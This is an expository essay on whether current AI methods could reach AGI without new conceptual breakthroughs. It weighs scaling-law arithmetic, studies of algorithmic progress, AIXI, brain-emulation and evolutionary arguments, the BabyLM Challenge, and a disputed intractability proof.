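The answer depends on where the floor is, which nobody knows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. He expects that near the floor, a small fall in loss will correspond to a large rise in ability.

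The choice of performance measure can matter even more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss after pretraining doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the supporting figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scores 137. The extra training behind o1 was a major advance judged by the benchmarks, but its gain measured by loss is about 1, meaning that it saved no computing power.

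### Ideas whose value grows with scale

Suppose an old method's reducible error falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, and a new idea lets developers reach any given error with a quarter of the compute. On a log-log plot of reducible error against compute, the new method's line runs parallel to the old one, so the idea reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at every scale.

Now suppose an idea changes the exponent from −0.05 to −0.06. Let C0 be the compute at which the two methods have the same error, and let C be the compute a developer uses with the new method. To match the resulting error, the old method needs compute C′, where (C′/C0)^0.05 = (C/C0)^0.06, so C′/C0 = (C/C0)^1.2. The gain, C′/C, is therefore (C/C0)^0.2, which grows without limit as C increases.

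| Compute spent on the new method | Gain from the constant-factor idea | Gain from the steeper exponent |
|---|---|---|
| C0/1,000 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 × C0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^5 × C0 | 4 | 10 |
| 10^10 × C0 | 4 | 100 |

A laboratory that tests both ideas at C0/1,000 would conclude that the steeper method wastes three-quarters of its compute, and would probably drop it. At 100 times C0, the steeper method multiplies effective compute by 2.5, but the constant-factor idea still looks better until about 1,000 times C0.

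Researchers can guard against this by training at several scales and comparing slopes. But over a hundredfold range of compute, the old method's reducible error falls by 21% and the new method's by 24%. Badly chosen settings for either method could easily hide a difference that small. Developers also usually have years of practice tuning the old method and very little tuning the new one.

A small experiment can miss a breakthrough even when the researchers have built it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. If such algorithms exist, a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of ideas as well as their use.

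### What the decomposition studies found

Several groups have tried to measure how much particular ideas contributed to past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used historical results from 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent networks. It estimates that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling about every eight months.

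They isolated the transformer's share by using their statistical model to predict the loss for a transformer and for another network with the same size and data, then converting the difference into compute. The transformer's gain was about sevenfold. Because gains multiply, its share of the 20,000-fold total is calculated with logarithms, and log 7 / log 20,000 is about 20%. That is nearly two years of average progress. They add that this estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute well. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer in the same study, which would raise its share to about 41%.

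Newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate in historical data. According to a later critique described by Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this could reduce the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by training models themselves. They started with a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals back to its earlier position increased the compute needed by 87%. Going back to an earlier way of encoding word positions increased it by 44%, and going back to an older activation function increased it by 17%. Switching the learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

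Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from older networks to the transformer, gives a total of 21.7 times. But a model with every improvement was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older network, because the improvements' effects partly overlapped. Even with generous published estimates for better data and other changes the group did not test, the total was 75.8 times, far below 22,000.

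Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. The group trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes and found an exponent of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. By the same arithmetic as above, the transformer's gain grows as compute to the power 0.39, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by six. If the two lines held far below the measured range, they would cross at around 10^13 operations, and someone testing a transformer with that much compute would have seen no benefit. An early-style transformer without four later refinements had an exponent of −0.089, so the refinements hardly changed the exponent.

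These curves, extended to the scale of training in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 operations), imply a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352-fold, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another 3.7-fold comes from the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Together these two changes account for 88% of the total. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Chinchilla correction as the repair of a single mistake in how people had been setting up transformers, which makes it a weak candidate for a conceptual breakthrough.

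The estimate of 3,360 is much less certain than the measured exponents. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights and used roughly 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant they tried.

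Data may deserve more of the credit than either study gives it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At 10^19 operations, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain, judged by ten fairly easy benchmarks. The period starts after the transformer's arrival, so the comparison leaves out the transformer's largest contribution. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main benefit was to make huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory. A comparison at 10^19 operations cannot measure the value of an idea that developers first need at 10^25.

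### Estimates for recent models

For models trained since 2023, researchers outside the companies have to rely on published scores. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link benchmarks that had no models in common. This let them compare a model from years ago with one too capable for any of the old benchmarks to measure. Combining the scale with estimates of training compute, they found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study.

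MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a later model matches an inefficient one with less compute, part of the saving comes from avoiding that inefficiency.

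Anthropic, which can see how much computing power its own training uses, also gives algorithms the larger role. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. The company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run, even with no limit on its internal research.

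He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A sufficiency claim therefore has to count more compute than the final training run uses. A company might train AGI with 10^26 operations after using a hundred times as many on experiments to find out how. The statement does not divide the gains among individual ideas, so it does not show how many ideas were behind the progress.

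### A few large ideas or many small ones

*From AGI to ASI* attributes the steady gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for the years up to 2023. They describe long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture, and say future progress may depend on finding new architectures.

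Some of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky comes from the scale at which the savings are measured. At around 10^15 operations, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together cut the computing power needed only about eightfold, and no single change looks decisive. At 10^22 operations, the transformer accounts for most of the saving. Hanson's picture of many small insights fits what a researcher with a small computer would see, and Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep ones fits the results at a large company. But the 72% share belongs to the transformer as a whole, so it is still unclear whether to count it as one insight or several.

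For models up to 2023, the period covered by controlled experiments, the evidence favours a few large changes, though it depends on a long extrapolation. The evidence for later years is much weaker. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning on reasoning, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Improvements in data come mostly from collecting and filtering, which looks more like Hanson's account.

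Annual rates cannot settle the question, because efficiency can appear to rise even when nobody has had a new idea. Suppose a company discovers one method, never improves it, and trains a larger model with it every year. The method's gain over an LSTM grows each year because the models are bigger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models would show efficiency growing by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but a constant twofold gain relative to an ordinary modern transformer. A forecaster who reads "sixfold a year" as the rate at which ideas arrive may therefore also be counting the growth of data centres.

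### With unlimited compute, the problem is already solved

If an idea's value is the compute it saves, then with unlimited compute most ideas would be worth nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a precise version of this limiting case. It acts in an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward after each action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to some future point.

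To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It keeps the programs that reproduce everything it has seen so far, given the actions it took, and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. Simpler explanations therefore count for more, and a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program. AIXI then calculates how much reward each possible action would lead to under each program, assuming that it also chooses as well as possible at every later step. It averages these totals using the weights and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

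This procedure isn't specific to chess, language or any other task. If some program describes the real environment, it is on the list from the start and is never eliminated, while programs that make false predictions are. AIXI's predictions therefore improve quickly with experience in any environment a computer could simulate. The theory has gaps. For instance, the weights depend on the programming language, and an unlucky choice can leave the agent convinced that exploring is too dangerous. Still, the theory completely specifies a general agent in a line or two of mathematics.

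No computer can run AIXI. To check whether a program reproduces the evidence, AIXI has to run the program, and some programs go on forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs in advance. A computer can approximate AIXI's weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

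Hutter also described a bounded version that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each a fixed number of steps. A computer could run this version in principle, but each decision takes about 2^l steps, multiplied by the time allowed per program. For l = 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, roughly one sentence, and a useful model of the world would surely need far more. A large training run today uses on the order of 10^26 operations, too few for even the first decision by a factor of about 10^275.

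What remains for AI researchers is to find ways to get AIXI's kind of behaviour at a price somebody can pay.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a thought experiment that assumes more compute than any real budget allows but less than AIXI needs. He asked what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 if they had 10^12 times as much compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a comparable project could have used about 3 × 10^35. His suggestions included enormous language models, agents trained on a huge range of games, detailed simulations of brains, and a simulation of evolution, which is among the options that need the most compute.

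The exercise separates two kinds of doubt about AGI. Someone who thinks that at least one of these projects would succeed believes that the ideas of 2020 were enough to build AGI with around 10^35 operations, and that later ideas have only reduced the computing power needed. Someone who thinks that all of them would fail may agree completely with the first person about what today's models can do, but believes that AGI needs an idea that even this much computing power can't replace.

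An increase of that size could also come within about two decades. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take 20 years. It estimates that "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, which would shorten the time to 12 years. But the faster rate depends on a steady supply of new ideas, so a forecast based on it cannot show that the ideas of 2020 were enough.

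The claim that AGI needs no further breakthrough has a definite meaning only for a specified computing budget. Suppose, for illustration, that current methods would produce AGI with 10^35 operations. A new idea performs the same as them at 10^20 operations but changes the scaling exponent from −0.05 to −0.06, which reduces the requirement to about 3 × 10^32. A developer who can use 10^36 operations does not need the idea. One limited to 10^33 needs it to reach AGI, so for that developer it counts as a conceptual breakthrough. One limited to 10^30 would need at least one more saving as well.

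The saving could come from many ideas combined. Cutting the computing power needed from 10^35 to 10^29 requires a millionfold gain in efficiency, which 20 independent improvements could provide if each doubled efficiency. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, this would take about 13 years, and at sixfold a year just under eight. But improvements often overlap, as the difference between 21.7 and 7.9 in the experiments showed, so 20 improvements that each double efficiency on their own would probably provide less than a millionfold gain together.

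### Abilities that compute might not buy

This measure assumes that the old method would eventually reach the target, which is sometimes false. A language model that can read only the last ten words of a text cannot use a name that appeared 500 words earlier, however long its developers train it. Its error levels off, and it never reaches a target error below that level. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined or, informally, that the old method would need infinite compute.

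Critics of LLMs could argue that some of the abilities AGI needs, such as continual learning, are like this, since no amount of compute spent before deployment can store later experience in a model's weights. A smooth loss curve does not rule this out. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. New abilities appeared as loss fell, but it was not clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels. Since the curve did not show when these abilities would appear, it does not guarantee that the remaining ones will.

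The usual solution is to look for another known method that could achieve the same result with a finite amount of computing power. For example, developers can give the ten-word model a longer window. They could also retrain a deployed model from scratch every night on everything it has experienced. At 10^26 operations per run, this would take about 4 × 10^28 operations a year for a single copy. Bounded AIXI covers far more cases. If a program of l bits can produce a skill, and the agent gets suitable feedback, then searching through all programs of that length takes a finite number of operations.

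This reply keeps the measure usable but does little to support the sufficiency claim, because a project that needs 10^301 operations is in practice as impossible as one that needs infinitely many. Nightly retraining might also fail for lack of data. An employee can learn from a single mistake, whereas an LLM might need many similar examples that do not exist, and the developers would have to find a way to generate them. Any estimate of what an ability requires has to include that data as well as the computation.

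In practice, a researcher may be unable to tell a true plateau from a very shallow slope. If the error on some task falls as C^−0.005, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by about 2%, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. Halving the error would take 2^200, or about 10^60, times as much compute. A critic who thinks the old method can never achieve the ability and an optimist who thinks it would only need enough compute would disagree about the shape of the curve, but both would have to conclude that AGI needs a better idea.

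## The human brain as an existence proof

Even if current methods level off short of AGI, the human brain is an existence proof that general intelligence is possible. An existence proof need not show how to build the thing, though. Birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

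### Existence and construction

Mathematicians often prove that something exists without being able to point to it. For example, London has several million residents with hair, and each has fewer than a million hairs, so at least two of them must have the same number, but this proof doesn't show which two.

The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in the late 1980s, is a similar result about neural networks. A simple network with one middle layer computes g(x) = Σ cᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the input, σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and the w, b and c values are the weights that training adjusts. For any continuous function f on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, the theorem guarantees that some network of this form, with enough units and the right weights, stays within that margin of f over the whole range. The online book *Neural Networks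 and Deep Learning* describes this informally as meaning that some network can compute or closely approximate any function, however wiggly.

When the input is a single number, the idea behind the proof is to approximate the function with a bar chart. A unit with very large weights acts as a step, jumping from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. Subtracting a second step a little further along leaves a narrow bar. A row of these bars, with heights chosen to match the function, forms the chart, and narrower bars make it more accurate.

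The number of bars this construction needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten bars might be enough for one input, but two inputs would need a grid of 100, and an image of just 100 pixels would need 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better-designed networks need far fewer units for many useful functions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small network will be enough.

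It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights. Building the bar chart requires knowing the function everywhere, but a training program has only a limited set of examples. It may end up with poor weights, or with weights that fit the examples but give wrong answers on everything else. Some functions, such as secret codes, are even designed to be hard to learn from examples. A network exists that computes the code, but if the code is good, no feasible amount of training on coded messages will produce that network.

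In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to a similar inference from the fact that something exists to the ability to build it. He argues that even if a large enough network must contain some circuit with everything intelligence requires, as a defender of LLMs might say, developers can get only the circuits their training methods can reach.

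The brain is better evidence than the theorem, because it fits inside a skull and acquires its abilities through growth and learning. A process that finds the right "weights" using a reasonable amount of resources therefore exists too, though people don't know how to reproduce it.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

One way around this ignorance would be to copy the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), sets out the argument in three premises:

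1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, unless a disaster, active prevention or a lack of interest stops it. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than AGI. He uses "emulating the brain" to mean simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior.

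Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that follow laws and interact lawfully. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. He argues from physics that if people can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as they like, they can simulate any machine made of them. He adds that scientists understand biological machines better all the time, with no limit in sight. The last premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human patterns of behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

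The premise about emulation is the weakest, because the brain's existence doesn't show that anyone could build a simulation of it. A full simulation may be physically possible but require more computing power than anyone will ever have. A practical one would have to leave out most of the detail, so its builders would need to know which details matter. Copying only the connections between neurons, and ignoring the chemistry inside them, might or might not be enough. Finding out could take major discoveries in neuroscience, though not necessarily a theory of intelligence.

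Chalmers considered software the main bottleneck in 2010 and wrote that "no-one has come close" to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Emulation has a limit that other methods lack, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

### Objections to the argument

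In 1961 the philosopher J.R. Lucas argued that the mind is not a machine. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas said that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can do something that no machine following those rules can. But the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician may have no way to check this for a system as complicated as a brain.

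Two other critics disputed the premise that a computer could emulate the brain. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did.

Chalmers thinks all these objections fail. He also replies, without arguing over their details, that the emulation argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer program. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be mechanical. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. If it uses processes below the level of symbols, artificial systems can do the same, and neural networks arguably already do.

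This reply supports the possibility of AI but not the sufficiency claim. If Penrose is right, no amount of scaling on ordinary chips will produce AGI, and the missing idea includes a new kind of hardware. Dreyfus's objection is much weaker today because he aimed it at symbolic programs, and LLMs are neural networks.

John Searle accepted that people might emulate a brain but denied that the result would have a mind. In Searle's best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block similarly argued that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

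The emulation argument requires only that the emulation behave like the brain. It doesn't depend on Chalmers's view that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have its mental life. A system that produced the outputs of a brilliant scientist would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Nor does a system have to understand anything to count as AGI, since the definition concerns what a system can do.

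The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical process affects what the brain does. If people could neither emulate that process nor create it artificially, human-level AI might be impossible. He sees little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### What the brain proves about energy and design

If the brain is a physical machine, general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, that comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, on chips that perform a trillion operations per joule, would use about 28 million kilowatt-hours, or 8,000 times as much.

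The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI system. Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every child has to learn from scratch. The brain's total also leaves out the energy spent on the evolution that produced it. The gap may come largely from hardware, because chips use a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor. Developers don't need to match the brain's efficiency if they can pay the electricity bill, so the gap alone does not show that AGI needs a new idea.

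The brain's existence also doesn't show whether present ideas are enough, because nobody used those ideas to build it. Benson-Tilsen points out that a piece of silicon doesn't contain the necessary ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges by default. The brain also doesn't prove that humans are clever enough to find its design. Chalmers argues that humans should be able to create human-level intelligence, since evolution produced it without foresight, but that is a separate argument.

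### A child's words and an LLM's words

Sceptics of current methods also use the brain as an existence proof, but of a better way to learn. Developers typically train LLMs on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A child who hears 20,000 words a day takes almost 14 years to hear 100 million, yet children speak fluently long before that age. So there seems to be a learning method that needs at most one ten-thousandth as many words, and LLM developers don't have it. Benson-Tilsen gives LLMs' need for so many examples as one reason to doubt that they have the makings of a strong mind.

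An optimist can accept all this and still expect current methods to produce AGI, if the chosen definition requires little learning from scarce data. An optimist can also reply that evolution has already done much of a child's learning, so the fair comparison is with an LLM that has finished pretraining. Such a model can often use an invented word correctly after seeing it once, although it loses the word when the session ends unless someone stores it.

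But evolution can't have passed on anything like the contents of an LLM's training data. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a trillion words of text take up several terabytes. Children must therefore inherit mostly a good starting structure and good rules for learning, and those may be what AI researchers are missing. Evolution explains why children have an advantage, but that doesn't show that known methods can match it.

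Counting words also understates how much information a child receives. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and adults respond to what the children say. So some of the difference may come from the kind of data rather than the learning method. This can't be the whole explanation, since blind children also learn to speak fluently.

Demski suggests that size may partly explain the difference, because larger models generally learn more from the same data. Today's LLMs could be like a parrot that has read the whole internet, good with textbook examples but poor at generalising because its brain is too small.

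Size alone seems unlikely to close a 10,000-fold gap, if current scaling laws are a guide. In a common form of these laws, a model's reducible error has one part that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. Suppose the two parts are equal, and the part due to data falls as D^−0.3, where D is the number of words. An infinitely large model would eliminate the part due to size, so the part due to data could double without raising the total error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have to come from better data or a better method.

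### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers have used the BabyLM Challenge to test how far improved methods can go. Competitors train language models on about as many words as a child might encounter. The "Strict" track allows up to 100 million words and the "Strict-Small" track up to 10 million, which is about 16 months of listening at 20,000 words a day. Other tracks have let models learn from images as well as text, or by interacting with a larger model.

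The rules limit data much more tightly than computation. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on how many operations it uses. A model in the Strict track can therefore process a billion words in total, and the contest rewards methods that use extra compute to make up for scarce data. This suits LLM developers who are running out of text, but makes the comparison with children less direct.

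The training text has not always resembled the language children encounter either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first year's text was developmentally plausible. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Later organisers changed the mix.

Much of the score comes from tests of grammar and basic knowledge. BLiMP, one of the main tests, uses pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests cover everyday facts and tracking objects as a text describes them moving.

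In the 2025 round, the organisers ranked models separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled human learners. The Strict-Small winner on language tasks was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, it adjusted how it chose which words to hide. Other strong entries combined this kind of training with ordinary next-word prediction, or used a related method that restores many hidden words over several steps. These are refinements and combinations of known techniques, so the gains give some support to the sufficiency claim.

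Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 round keeps both standard tracks and adds a multilingual one for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese. Other languages make the test more demanding, because a child can learn any language, while a method that works only on English may depend on quirks of English.

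Demski used to see the amount of data LLMs need as a sign of a deeper limit, but changed position after reading about BabyLM. Demski says that transformers can match GPT-2 using a human-sized amount of data, given some changes to the architecture and repeated passes through the text. Developers who run short of text could adopt the same methods, which might also help their models generalise better. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 performs much worse than current LLMs.

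Both have a point. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, or several billion words. Matching GPT-2 with 100 million words would cut the data needed by a factor of between 50 and 100, a large improvement. But a 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words can hold a sensible conversation, follow a long argument and learn a new game from a short explanation, and GPT-2 could do none of these reliably. BabyLM shows that the usual way of training language models wastes data. Showing that known ideas can close the gap with humans would require a model that has a teenager's abilities after training on about as many words as a teenager has heard.

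### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

A more radical argument is that, although the brain computes, nobody could recreate its abilities by learning from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They present a mathematical proof that building human-like AI from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast that any attempt at realistic scale would require an astronomical amount.

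Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as the available time allows from a distribution D of situations and human responses. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. Ingenia's conditions are better than any real engineer's:

- The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail.
- Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
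- A program that meets the standard definitely exists.
- The program has to do only slightly better than chance, and Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding it.

Let B be the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the human-like ones in situation s. The program A must satisfy Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), where n is the number of bits in the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n. Random choice would succeed 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program would have to succeed at least 5.1% of the time.

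The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to tell which. An efficient learning method would let Ingenia solve this problem too. Ingenia could run the method on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would almost certainly be no such predictor. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, Hirahara's problem has no efficient solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

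Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human-like but fails careful tests. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest go further and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. If they are right, the sufficiency claim is false, and no conceptual breakthrough in learning could help, because the theorem covers all future learning methods. The theorem would not rule out emulation, though, since someone who scans a brain has access to its mechanism as well as its behaviour.

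Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses D in two senses. In the task description, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

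Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection used in the competition that AlexNet won. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

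A defender could say that human behaviour is nearly as varied as an arbitrary distribution, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps, which make the algorithm easier to learn if the data includes them. When people follow very complicated algorithms, somebody has usually published the code. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Moves in a human chess game, for example, nearly always obey the rules.

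This objection defeats the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Whether it is depends on the learning method's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn to recognise them relatively easily because their biases suit images. Children learn human behaviour from a few years of experience, which shows that some set of biases suits it. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find biases good enough for AGI, but nobody has proved that finding them is impossible.

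## Evolution as an existence proof

Children are born with learning biases that came from evolution. Random mutations change a species' genes, and the variants that leave more offspring spread. This process involves no foresight or understanding of learning. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible. Evolution appears to prove that a search can find intelligence even if nobody understands it, which is more useful for engineers to know.

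Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an early version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 Moravec wrote that evolution had produced several examples of intelligence, which should make people confident of doing the same "in short order". He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had all achieved before humans did. Those three groups evolved flight separately, so it can't have depended on a single lucky event, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once as far as anyone knows.

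Chalmers offers an argument from evolution alongside the one about emulating the brain. It has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.

The second premise seems plausible because evolution works without forethought, so people, who can plan, should be able to work much faster. Chalmers accepts that a critic could still reject it, for example by arguing that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder, and the argument then depends on how lucky evolution was. Someone who suspects extraordinary luck will now deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way.

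### Two versions of the argument

The two premises leave open whether people would copy evolution's method or find their own. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as separate arguments. In the argument from problem difficulty, engineers may use any method:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
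4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build human-level AI before too long.

"Human-level" here means matching or exceeding people in virtually every domain of interest, which is close to AGI. "Not hard" means a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence.

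Without such a path, where each improvement put the next one within reach, evolution would have needed extraordinary luck to find the brain. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10^40 blind trials would be only enough to test every possible genome of 66 letters, and the human genome has about three billion.

The third premise compares evolution with engineers. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, while engineers have theory and planning. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern humans. If planning also speeds up the search for intelligence, engineers will face no more difficulty than evolution did. But planning may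 help more with some problems than with others. Shulman and Bostrom add that any optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside this argument. If that evidence were strong enough, the argument from evolution would be unnecessary, because engineers could then solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

The third premise also allows for any number of new insights by engineers along the way. The argument from problem difficulty could therefore be sound even if the sufficiency claim is false, because it would show that people can find the missing ideas without showing that none are missing.

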